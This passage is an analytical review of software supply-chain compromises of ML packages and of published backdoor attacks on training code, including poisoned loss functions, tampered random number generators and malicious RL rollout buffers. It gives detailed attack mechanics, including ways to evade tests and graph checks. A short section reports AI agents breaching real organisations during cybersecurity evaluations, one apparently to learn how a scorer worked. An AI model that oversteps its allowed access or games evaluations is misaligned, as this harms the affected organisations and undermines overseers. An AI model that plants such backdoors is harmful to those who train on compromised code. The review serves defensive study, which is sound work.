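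In the second round, the attackers used an API token, a long-lived key for uploading packages, that was still available to the workflow. PyPI suspects that the token dated from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. These releases had no attestation and matched nothing in the repository. Installers could have rejected them for that reason, but they did not yet make such checks.

The payload was XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) date the attack to 4–7 December and estimate that the malicious releases were available for more than 12 hours. According to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*, a developer warned about version 8.3.41 in a public GitHub thread, and others soon confirmed the problem. TechTarget's headline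 is misleading, because the attackers put the miner in the Python package that runs the model, not in the model itself.

### Stolen credentials and a security scanner

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Its automated build ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. In early 2026 attackers compromised Trivy. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, traces this to a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository, from which the hacking group TeamPCP reportedly stole an access token. The compromised scanner then exposed LiteLLM's upload credentials.

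According to a timeline by the security company Integrity360, the attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers had apparently bypassed the project's build system and uploaded both versions straight to PyPI. The source on GitHub was clean, so people who installed from it were safe. Users of the official Docker image, which bundles LiteLLM with everything it needs, were also safe because its developers had fixed the version of each dependency in advance.

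Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM contained the malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, part of a gateway that companies run between their own programs and the model providers. The code ran only when that file was run. Version 1.82.8 added `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes files of this type whenever it starts, so the malware ran with every Python program in the same installation, and even a training script that never used LiteLLM would have started it.

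The GitHub report *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8 PyPI package* points out that the wheel's `RECORD` file, which lists the files in the wheel, included `litellm_init.pth` with a correct hash. `RECORD` can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who builds the wheel also writes `RECORD` and can list a malicious file with its correct hash.

The malware searched for SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looked as if it belonged to the project. The attackers' mistake in the `.pth` file made the number of running processes grow exponentially, which crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch. Its researchers investigated and found the malware at 11:48 UTC.

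LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, which blocked further installations. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. If the releases had been available for only 40 minutes after the first upload, they would have been blocked by 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch made its discovery. PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and imposed the quarantine at about 13:11.

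In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute across all versions, so PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations fetched whatever version was latest. The number of victims is harder to estimate because an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

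PyPI attributes the attack on telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service, to the same exposure of credentials through Trivy. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and reports from a group of trusted users then triggered an automatic quarantine. The malicious releases were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

### A compromised training framework

Of the six packages, PyTorch Lightning most resembles an RL training library. Users supply a model and a loss function, and Lightning runs the training loop. On 30 April 2026 somebody published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that they appeared 13 minutes apart and contained the same payload. The second release changed only some metadata and the code that loaded the payload. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security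 tools, interprets these changes as an attempt to avoid detection.

Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, where the newest was 2.6.1, from 30 January. Hopper (2026) concludes that the attackers uploaded the malicious files directly to PyPI, as they had with LiteLLM. It is less certain how they gained permission to upload. Sonatype attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account, but the maintainers' own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation when they last updated it on 12 May.

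The attackers' identity is also unclear. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* mentions technical similarities to the LiteLLM attack and a message in which TeamPCP claimed responsibility. However, nobody had independently verified the claim, and the message could have been a false lead.

The attackers had altered `__init__.py`, the file that Python runs when a program imports a package, so running `import lightning` in a training script was enough to start a hidden background process. The process downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, if it was not already installed, and used it to run an 11-megabyte script that the attackers had deliberately made hard to read. The script collected credentials for GitHub and for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. OSV's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026) reports that the script also took cryptocurrency data and the user's command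 history. The malware tried to use the stolen credentials to spread to other repositories and packages.

The security company Socket flagged both releases 18 minutes after their upload, according to Hopper, and PyPI then quarantined the whole project. Lightning averages 311,000 downloads a day, or about 3,900 every 18 minutes, but this figure includes downloads of older versions.

A user checking for the compromise also had to know which name to search for. The maintainers' advisory lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, while OSV's malware entry lists it as `lightning`.

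### Two incidents with AI agents in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. One model had made a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Earlier that month OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, also during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That conclusion does not settle whether they altered any hosted models or code, which matters because RL users download checkpoints from Hugging Face.

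### What the payloads did

The malware in torchtriton, LiteLLM, telnyx and PyTorch Lightning stole information, mostly keys and passwords. The malware in Ultralytics installed a cryptocurrency miner, and the XZ backdoor gave its attacker a way into servers. As the investigators describe them, none of these payloads altered rewards, observations, a loss function or a policy's weights. None of the six is therefore a confirmed case of a package changing training logic to plant a backdoor in a policy, though six cases are too few to show that this has never happened.

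PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals upload tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use them to infect the packages those developers maintain. The attack that spread from Trivy to LiteLLM followed this pattern.

The attackers also had much of the access they would have needed to plant a policy backdoor. The malicious version of Lightning, the package that manages the training loop, began running inside the training script. It could have replaced the user's loss function before the first weight update, but instead it started a separate process to look for passwords. The `.pth` file in LiteLLM would have run at the start of any RL experiment in the same Python installation.

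A malicious release could plant a backdoor even if it is available only briefly. A quarantine prevents new installations but does not remove the package from machines that already have it. Suppose a researcher installs a malicious release at noon and starts a three-day training run. PyPI quarantines the release at 1 pm, but the run continues with the malicious code until it ends. The researcher would then have to realise that a run that finished normally had used the bad release.

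People discovered these compromises through noticeable symptoms, so the absence of known RL cases is also limited evidence that none occurred. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins, and LiteLLM's malware crashed a computer. Lightning's malware started an unexpected program and contained a huge unreadable script. Code that adds a small bonus to certain rewards need not cause any of these symptoms. It does not have to contact the internet, and its extra arithmetic would be hard to notice in a program that already performs billions of calculations.

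Checks made after an incident may also miss an altered reward function in an RL library. After the attack on LiteLLM, its developers searched older releases for known signs of this particular malware and compared each release with the corresponding version in the repository. LiteLLM reports that the last 20 versions showed no signs of compromise and that an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed the work. The search for known signs would miss an altered reward function. The comparison would find one only if the attacker had added it to the wheel but not to the repository, as happened with the malware in LiteLLM and apparently in Lightning.

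## Malicious code in the loss computation

None of the six real compromises altered training logic, but in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already shown how a package could do so. They rewrote only the code that computes the loss, and the models they trained with it learned a backdoor. Their experiments used supervised learning, for instance on labelled photographs, and none involved an RL agent.

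The attack is called blind because the attacker does not see the training data, the training run or the resulting model. The attacker does need to know the task, the likely network designs and the general kind of data. For example, a white pixel would be a poor trigger in photographs of the Arctic, where many pixels are already white. The malicious code can compute gradients, which describe how the loss changes with each weight, but it cannot apply them. It only returns a loss value, and the user's unaltered optimiser changes the weights.

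Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, sorted backdoor attacks into six groups and judged that poisoning code requires the least access and could reach the most victims. Users may also miss the poisoned code. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted to using external code without inspecting it. That is better evidence than Vyas and colleagues gave for the same claim, though it is not specific to RL.

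### Two tasks in one loss

When the training program asks for the loss on a batch, the malicious code does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary loss, $\ell_m$, from the clean inputs and their correct answers.
2. It copies the inputs, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's answer. In the main experiment that answer was always "hen".
3. It runs the model on the copies and computes a backdoor loss, $\ell_{m^*}$.
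4. It returns a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*} + \alpha_2\,\ell_{ev}$$

The last term is optional and trains the model to evade a particular backdoor detector. Training the model to evade Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches that change a model's answer, lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

The weights $\alpha$ are hard to choose. The two tasks conflict, since a picture of a dog with the trigger should be labeled a dog for one and a hen for the other. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model performs badly on its intended task and the user discards it. The right balance depends on the data and the model, and an attacker who cannot watch the training run cannot try several settings and keep the best.

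### Setting the weights during training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code therefore works out the weights as training proceeds, with the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). The algorithm takes the gradient of each loss and looks for weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the solution for two losses. With $g_m$ for the main gradient and $g_b$ for the backdoor gradient, it is

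$$\alpha_0 = \frac{(g_b - g_m)\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_m - g_b\rVert^2}, \qquad \alpha_1 = 1 - \alpha_0$$

where any $\alpha_0$ below 0 becomes 0 and any above 1 becomes 1.

Take a model with two weights, where $g_m = (4, 1)$ and $g_b = (-1, 1)$. The gradients disagree about the first weight and agree about the second. The top of the fraction is $(-5, 0)\cdot(-1, 1) = 5$ and the bottom is 25, so $\alpha_0 = 0.2$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.8$. The combined gradient is $0.2\,(4, 1) + 0.8\,(-1, 1) = (0, 1)$. The disagreement has cancelled out, and the optimiser changes only the weight on which both tasks agree. With a step size of 0.1, the approximate changes in the losses are:

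| Weights | Change in main loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (1 and 0) | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Equal (0.5 and 0.5) | −0.7 | +0.05 |
| MGDA (0.2 and 0.8) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Equal weights make the backdoor task slightly worse, while MGDA improves both tasks. A small enough MGDA step always improves both unless the shortest combination is zero, in which case the algorithm has found no direction that helps both. In the example, however, the main task improves far more slowly than it would without the attack. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) reports that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods and gives no explicit control over which compromise between the tasks it reaches. A blind attacker therefore has to accept whatever balance results.

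Fixed weights worked better in practice than this argument suggests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read two-digit numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. Giving each of the three losses a fixed weight of 0.33 produced 94.5% accuracy on the ordinary task and 93% to 94% on the backdoors. MGDA reached 96.0% on the ordinary task and about 95% on the backdoors. The paper's text puts MGDA's advantage on the ordinary task at 3% or more, but its table shows 1.6 points. An attacker who guessed equal weights would have planted both backdoors in this model and lowered its ordinary-task accuracy by 1.3 points compared with clean training.

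### Results on images and text

The largest experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Task | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy, clean → backdoored | Accuracy on backdoor task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full training | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet, further training of a finished model | Nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 99% |
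| ImageNet, further training | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 99% |
| ImageNet, further training | A toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 98% |

In one experiment, the trigger switched the model from counting faces to recognising four particular people. The backdoored model succeeded at this 62% of the time, compared with 4% for a clean model. In the film review experiment, the backdoored model classed reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, however hostile they were. A clean model already did so for 53% of the test cases, so the 98% success rate overstates the attack's effect. But the attacker does not have to add this trigger to the deployed model's inputs, because ordinary reviewers mention Ed Wood by name.

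### Extra time, extra memory and weak tests

The attack adds one pass through the model for each batch it poisons, and two backward passes to compute the gradients for MGDA. It also uses more memory, because each pass stores its intermediate results. The attacker can reduce both the extra computation and the extra memory. In full ImageNet training, the malicious code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2, late in the run. For the film reviews, a version that needed less computation attacked one batch in ten and replaced half of the inputs in that batch, a poisoning rate of 5%. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

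Chen and Pattabiraman give timings for a related attack, also on supervised learning. Their malicious loss code turns each training image into a matching image of random noise and makes the model memorise both. Somebody who holds, say, a patient's scan can later recreate its noise image and query the model, whose response reveals whether the scan was in the training data. The attack increased training time from 85 minutes to 165, or to 108 when the code replaced 30% of the training images with noise images instead of adding to them. Chen and Pattabiraman argue that users would not notice, because running times vary with hardware and settings. This seems optimistic for the slower version, since a user who upgrades a package and repeats last week's run on the same machine would probably wonder why it takes nearly twice as long.

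Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that, in 2020, the automated tests in three popular PyTorch projects (fairseq, transformers and fast.ai) checked only the loss's shape, meaning its dimensions as an array. The poisoned loss is a single number, as a loss normally is, so it passes this check. The researchers' modified version of transformers passed all the project's unit tests.

Tests that checked values would be stronger, but random variation between runs on graphics processors makes exact comparison difficult. The delayed start also helps the attacker, because a quick test on a new model would run only the legitimate calculation. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 categories has a loss of about 6.9, well above the threshold of 2 at which the attack starts.

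### A signed computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a defence based on the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the inputs to the loss. PyTorch builds this graph to compute gradients. The backdoor loss needs its own pass through the model, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert would inspect the graph of the honest program once, then sign and publish it. The user's software would compare its own graph with the signed one at every training step, because the attack still works if it runs in only some steps.

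The defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code and cannot tamper with the trusted graph. But a malicious Python package could also replace the function that compares the graphs, so the check would need to run somewhere the package cannot access.

An attacker might also poison the loss without adding a branch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to do this while preserving accuracy, but their own less compute-intensive attack suggests one. If the malicious code overwrites some inputs and answers before the model's only pass, the operations stay the same and only the values change. This would work where the loss code handles the inputs itself, as it does in transformers. Chen and Pattabiraman's swapped images also need no extra pass, though their main attack adds a network layer that a graph check could find. Neither paper tests such a variant against the signed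 graph.

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes malicious compilers that reinsert a backdoor into a model after its graph has passed a structural scan.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Since neither loss-code paper trained an RL agent, the following is analysis and not an experimental result.

PPO's loss would be a convenient hiding place, because it already adds several terms together. Malicious code in the `train` method could copy a batch of observations, put the trigger $\Delta$ into the copies and add the term

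$$\ell_{m^*} = -\log \pi(a^\dagger \mid s')$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the target action and $s'$ a triggered observation. If the policy gives the target action a probability of 0.25, the term is 1.39; at 0.95 it is 0.05. The optimiser would therefore make the target action more likely whenever the trigger appears. The code needs no rewards for this, and the environment never has to display the trigger. The rollout buffer would contain only clean samples, so even a user who had saved every sample would find nothing wrong with them.

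The attack's timing also depends on supervised learning. An image classifier's loss falls as it learns, and the malicious code uses that fall to determine when to start. PPO's policy loss does not fall in the same way, because Stable-Baselines3 rescales the advantages in each batch to average zero. The policy loss is therefore close to zero at the start of each round of updates, however well trained the agent is. The code would have to count updates or track the agent's return instead.

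The larger difference is that an RL agent's data depend on its own actions. If the backdoor makes a CartPole agent push left slightly too often even without the trigger, the pole tips sooner, and the agent's next buffer fills with shorter episodes from different positions. A classifier with a similar fault would still train on the same photographs. The agent's fault might then grow, or the agent might learn to correct it because pushing left too often earns less reward. PPO's clipping offers no direct protection, since it limits the ordinary policy term and not the one the attacker adds. MGDA's loss weights might also swing erratically, because policy gradients from small batches are noisy.

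The added term also trains the agent on only one decision at a time. During training, the agent never encounters the consequences of a triggered action, so an attack that needs ten target actions in a row would probably need the trigger to stay in view for all ten.

A signed graph would detect the extra pass over the triggered copies, but not a malicious rollout buffer that changes rewards. Rewards enter PPO's loss as plain numbers through the advantages, so changing them doesn't change the operations in the graph.

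### Tampered random numbers

An attacker can also interfere with training through a package that contains no RL code. Training programs use random numbers to set a network's initial weights, choose actions and shuffle batches. These numbers usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. An attacker who controls the generator can choose the numbers it returns.

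*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn random noise into pictures guided by a text prompt. The malicious code replaced the function that supplies the noise and left the model's weights untouched. When the user typed a prompt the attacker had anticipated, the model produced exactly the attacker's picture in all 100 trials on each of three models. The attack works because the same noise and prompt normally give the same picture, which is also why many users fix the random seed when they want to reproduce one.

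The results are much weaker for unknown prompts, although the abstract describes the attack as independent of the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pictures from unknown prompts scored 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 with genuine randomness. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the attack, which the paper calls "inherently undetectable", but comparing the installed package with a clean copy could expose the replaced function. A user who got three identical pictures might well investigate too.

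A language model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, much as an RL policy chooses an action. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that made the small language model GPT-2 output the attacker's chosen token in 99.6% of 540 trials without changing its probabilities. An equivalent attack in RL would be simple. Suppose a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.25, and the program moves left whenever it draws a number below 0.25. A tampered random number generator that returns 0.1 whenever the trigger is present would make the agent move left each time.

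Both attacks act while the finished model is running, so removing the package ends them. They would also fail against a deployed agent that always takes its most probable action, since it draws no random number. Planting a lasting backdoor in an RL policy is harder. The attacker would have to force the agent to try the target action during training and also make that action turn out well, because the agent learns to avoid actions that turn out badly. If the simulator draws its chance events from the same generator, tampered numbers could make those events favor the target action whenever the trigger is present, with no change to the reward code. This is also analysis, as neither demonstration involved training.

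*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that an attacker can backdoor a much simpler kind of learner even when the training itself is honest. The learner uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen functions and trains only the weights that combine them. The attacker manipulates only the random choice of functions. Under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, nobody with realistic computing power can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with all its weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turned the construction into working code with ordinary numerical libraries. The 2022 proof does not extend to typical RL policies, which train every layer.

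Statistical tests of a random number generator may not reveal tampering. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the random numbers used to certify that a classifier resists small changes to its input. The certificates misstated the classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the randomness tests suggested by NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the tampering.

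You, Zheng and colleagues recommend a hardware device that draws random numbers from quantum processes. The device brought the similarity of the pictures back to normal levels. They concede that an operating system's source of randomness would also stop the fixed-noise and fixed-seed attacks, at almost no cost. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) presents RNGGuard, software that enforces rules on where PyTorch programs get their random numbers. RL researchers fix seeds so that others can repeat their runs, which gives them a reason to keep ordinary generators. They can at least check that a given seed yields the same numbers as on a clean installation, although a generator that produces different numbers only when the trigger appears would pass this check.

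## A malicious rollout buffer

TrojanentRL is the published attack closest to malicious code in an RL library. Vyas and colleagues replaced the rollout buffer in a training program with one that falsifies two or three samples in every ten thousand, using a method from an older attack, TrojDRL. In some games the agents learned a reliable backdoor. Unlike the blind attack on loss code, which changes what the optimiser minimises, TrojanentRL changes only the stored samples.

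### TrojDRL

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented what they believed to be the first training-time backdoor attack on deep RL agents. They attacked an advantage actor-critic algorithm, a relative of PPO in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates the value. Training lasted 80 million steps of an Atari game. Once every 4,000 steps, the attack interfered:

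1. It stamped a three-by-three-pixel square in the top left corner of the frame.
2. In the "strong" version, it also overrode the agent's choice, imposing the target action half the time and some other action the other half. In the "weak" version, the agent chose for itself.
3. It replaced the reward with +1 if the action was the target action and with −1 if it was not.

The strong version represents a company that trains agents for clients and can change anything in the training run, while the weak version represents someone who has tampered only with the environment.

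The −1 matters as much as the +1. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the value network predicted. If every triggered frame led to a high reward, the value network would learn to predict one, and no action would do better than predicted. In the version that Kiourti and colleagues published in 2020, the attack on Breakout failed when they gave the +1 but left out the −1. Their pseudocode mistakenly calls the reward routine only when the agent has taken the target action, so an implementation that followed it literally would also leave out the −1.

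Timing matters too. The attack on Breakout worked with 20,000 falsified states spread evenly over the run, but failed with the same number packed into the beginning, the middle or the end. With a million falsified states, the agent never learned to play the game.

Kiourti and colleagues report that their backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time in all five games they tested. When a backdoored agent saw the trigger continuously in Breakout, it lost a life after 24 frames on average in the strong version and 27 in the weak one, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. A normal agent lasted 822 frames. The gap was smaller in Crazy Climber, where the backdoored agent lasted 423 frames and the normal one 664, but the backdoored agent scored no points before it failed, while the normal one scored 13,870.

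### From the training run to the library

TrojDRL interferes at times set in advance, so it doesn't need to track the agent's progress. That makes it suitable for a package whose author will never see the training run. Vyas and colleagues put it into the rollout buffer of the same actor-critic program that Kiourti and colleagues had used. The buffer is convenient because the training program already passes it every observation, action and reward. Earlier supervised-learning attacks that hid a trigger detector in a network's design needed extra code to route the original image to the detector, and a reviewer might notice that code.

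The malicious buffer contains a small detector that looks for a white pixel in the corner of the image. A sample then takes the following route:

1. The training program passes the buffer a frame, the agent's action and the reward.
2. The detector checks the corner. If the pixel isn't white, the buffer stores the sample unchanged.
3. If the pixel is white, the buffer changes the reward in favour of the target action.
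4. The program computes advantages from the stored rewards, and the unaltered learning algorithm uses them to update the policy.

Suppose the target action in Breakout is "left", and the ball is falling to the paddle's right. Moving left misses the ball and earns nothing further. Moving right returns it, and two steps later the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, worth 0.98 after discounting. The value network expects 0.60 in either case. With TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1, the advantages are:

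| Frame | Action | Stored reward | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Left | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Clean | Right | 0 | 0.98 | +0.38 |
| Triggered | Left | +1 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| Triggered | Right | −1 | −0.02 | −0.62 |

The algorithm therefore discourages the bad move in the clean frame and encourages it in the triggered one. Judging by the table, the attack needs the −1 because the bonus alone would only make up for the missed ball. Moving right in the triggered frame would then return 0.98, slightly less than the 1.00 for moving left.

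The policy network's weights $\theta$ change according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $A$ the advantage. Suppose the policy starts by giving each of four actions a probability of 0.25, and the update acts directly on the network's output scores with a step size of 1. One update from the clean "left" sample lowers the probability of moving left in that frame from 25% to about 15%. One update from the triggered "left" sample raises it from 25% to about 33%.

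Treating the two frames separately makes the attack look easier than it is. A real network uses the same weights for both frames, which differ only in one corner. At TrojDRL's rate, it also trains on 3,999 clean frames for every triggered one, so it has to learn from few examples that the corner matters. Kiourti and colleagues found that smaller patches require more falsified samples.

The false rewards also affect clean samples. The program computes returns backwards from the end of each stretch of play, so an extra reward of 1 adds 0.99 to the return of the step before, whose frame had no trigger. This does little harm when one step in 4,000 is falsified, but it becomes more of a problem as the poisoning rate rises.

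### What the buffer changes

Vyas and colleagues describe the buffer's work in several ways that do not agree.

| Where they describe it | Observation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, on rewards | Not mentioned | Not altered directly | Altered |
| Main text, on the trigger | Altered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Comparison with the weak TrojDRL attack | Altered | Not altered | Altered |
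| Table comparing RL attacks | Altered | Altered | Altered |
| Caption of the buffer diagram | Altered | Altered | Not mentioned |
| Appendix text | Altered | Not mentioned | Altered |

The account in the third row is the most coherent. The weak TrojDRL attack changes observations and rewards but lets the agent choose its own actions. Vyas and colleagues say that their backdoored model resembles one produced by that attack. If the buffer also overwrites actions, as the comparison table indicates, their attack is closer to the strong TrojDRL attack.

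They are also unclear about how the trigger gets into the training frames. A detector can only react to a white pixel that is already there, and normal play should not produce one. The appendix attributes the trigger to "the adversary", but the attacker is absent when the victim trains. The stated poisoning rate implies that something adds the pixel on a schedule, most likely the buffer itself.

According to the main text, the buffer manipulates observations before the policy network receives them. But in Stable-Baselines3, the buffer receives each sample only after the agent has acted, so a malicious buffer could work in two ways. Python would let it reach outside its own code and change the frame before the agent receives it. Or it could add the trigger only to the stored copy, which would pair a triggered frame with an action the agent chose from a clean one.

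An actor-critic program like the one in the experiments can learn from such mismatched pairs, because it recalculates the action's probability from the stored frame. PPO would be a harder target, because its clipping depends on the recorded probability, which here belongs to the clean frame. If the recorded probability of "left" was 0.25 and the clip range is 0.2, the sample stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.30 in the triggered frame. Vyas and colleagues did not test TrojanentRL with PPO, so this is inferred from how PPO works, but it suggests that an attacker could not simply copy their buffer into any library.

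The experiments also did not test whether an attacker could distribute such a buffer. As evidence that this is possible, Vyas and colleagues cite the torchtriton and XZ compromises and "AIJacking", an attack that exploits renamed accounts or projects on Hugging Face. These are reasonable evidence that malicious code can reach users, but none involved a tampered rollout buffer.

### Results on six Atari games

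Vyas and colleagues trained agents on six games for 80 million steps each, with 32 copies of the game running in parallel. The poisoning rate was 0.020% on Pong (about 16,000 falsified samples) and 0.025% on each of the other games (about 20,000). They evaluated the attacks over 150 episodes.

The chance rates below assume the standard Atari software's reduced sets of useful actions: four in Breakout, six in Pong, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, nine in Beam Rider and 18 in Seaquest. Vyas and colleagues don't state how many actions their agents had, but they used the training program of Kiourti and colleagues, who show four for Breakout. In each pair of figures, TrojanentRL comes first and TrojDRL second.

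| Game | Chance rate | Attack success rate | Clean performance | Drop in return with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.7% | 97.20% / 98.85% | 100.00% / 98.66% | 100.00% / 87.75% |
| Breakout | 25.0% | 29.86% / 26.90% | 97.80% / 94.86% | 40.80% / 53.13% |
| Q\*bert | 16.7% | 31.30% / 32.87% | 89.52% / 78.04% | 70.88% / 75.35% |
| Space Invaders | 16.7% | 23.46% / 26.80% | 98.00% / 95.49% | 77.89% / 72.63% |
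| Seaquest | 5.6% | 96.74% / 99.47% | 75.83% / 76.20% | 98.67% / 97.78% |
| Beam Rider | 11.1% | 100.00% / 100.00% | 91.27% / 89.97% | 92.20% / 93.45% |

TrojanentRL planted a backdoor that almost always produces the target action on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider. The effect was much weaker on the other three games, where the success rate was above chance by 4.9 percentage points on Breakout, 6.8 on Space Invaders and 14.6 on Q\*bert. Even these margins may overstate the effect, because a trained agent doesn't press buttons at random. If a clean Breakout agent moves left 30% of the time, a success rate of 29.86% would be no evidence of a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues compared their agents with a normal one for this reason, but Vyas and colleagues give no such baseline.

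The trigger still reduced the agents' returns in the three games by 41% to 78%. In Space Invaders, an agent lost over three quarters of its return but took the target action less than a quarter of the time. That might satisfy an attacker who only wants the agent to fail, but not one who needs the robot to accelerate at a particular crossroads.

Clean performance also varied. The Seaquest agent lost about a quarter of its score even without the trigger. A user who knows what a normal agent scores would probably investigate, although they might blame the settings first.

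### A doubtful baseline

Vyas and colleagues conclude that TrojanentRL matches or beats TrojDRL and credit the buffer's trigger detection for the improvement. The table supports this only for clean performance, where TrojanentRL did better on five of the six games. Its attack success rate was lower on four games, equal on one and higher only on Breakout. The drop in return was larger on three games and smaller on three. Most of the differences are small, and Vyas and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs, so they could be due to chance. By comparison, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) averages its results over five training runs with different random seeds.

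The TrojDRL figures should be treated with caution. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, had already tested TrojDRL on four of the same games, and their clean performance figures match Vyas and colleagues' to the hundredth of a percent: 98.66%, 94.86%, 78.04% and 95.49%. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely. The drop in return is also identical on Pong. On Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, Cui and colleagues report drops of 3.13%, 5.35% and 32.63%, while Vyas and colleagues report 53.13%, 75.35% and 72.63%, which are higher by exactly 50, 70 and 40 percentage points. Vyas and colleagues seem to have taken at least part of their baseline from some version of *BadRL*, and one of the two tables may contain errors.

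If so, the comparison may not have been on equal terms. Cui and colleagues report poisoning rates of only 0.002% to 0.003% for their results but do not make clear whether TrojDRL had the same limit. If it did, it used about a tenth of the falsified samples that Kiourti and colleagues used, and TrojanentRL, with roughly the full number, did no better than this weakened TrojDRL on the three difficult games.

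It also did far worse than the original. Kiourti and colleagues reported success rates of at least 99% on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders with the same training program and poisoning rate. The trigger may partly explain the difference, since a single white pixel is harder to learn than a nine-pixel square. The way success was counted may also contribute, because if some frames in Vyas and colleagues' triggered episodes had no trigger, ordinary play would dilute the figure. Neither explanation accounts for the near-perfect results on the other games.

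### More efficient attacks in the same place

A better attack could use the same buffer. BadRL falsifies samples only where the target action would do the most damage. It measures the damage as

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, a^*) - Q^*(s, a^\dagger)$$

where $Q^*$ is the return under the best possible play after a given action, $a^*$ the best action and $a^\dagger$ the target action. In the Breakout example, moving right returns 0.98 and moving left returns 0, so the state has an attack value of 0.98. BadRL also tailors the trigger to the states it attacks. On Breakout, Cui and colleagues report a success rate of 100% with 0.003% of samples falsified.

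The attacker has to estimate $Q^*$ beforehand in a simulator of the victim's task, which the author of a general-purpose buffer doesn't know.

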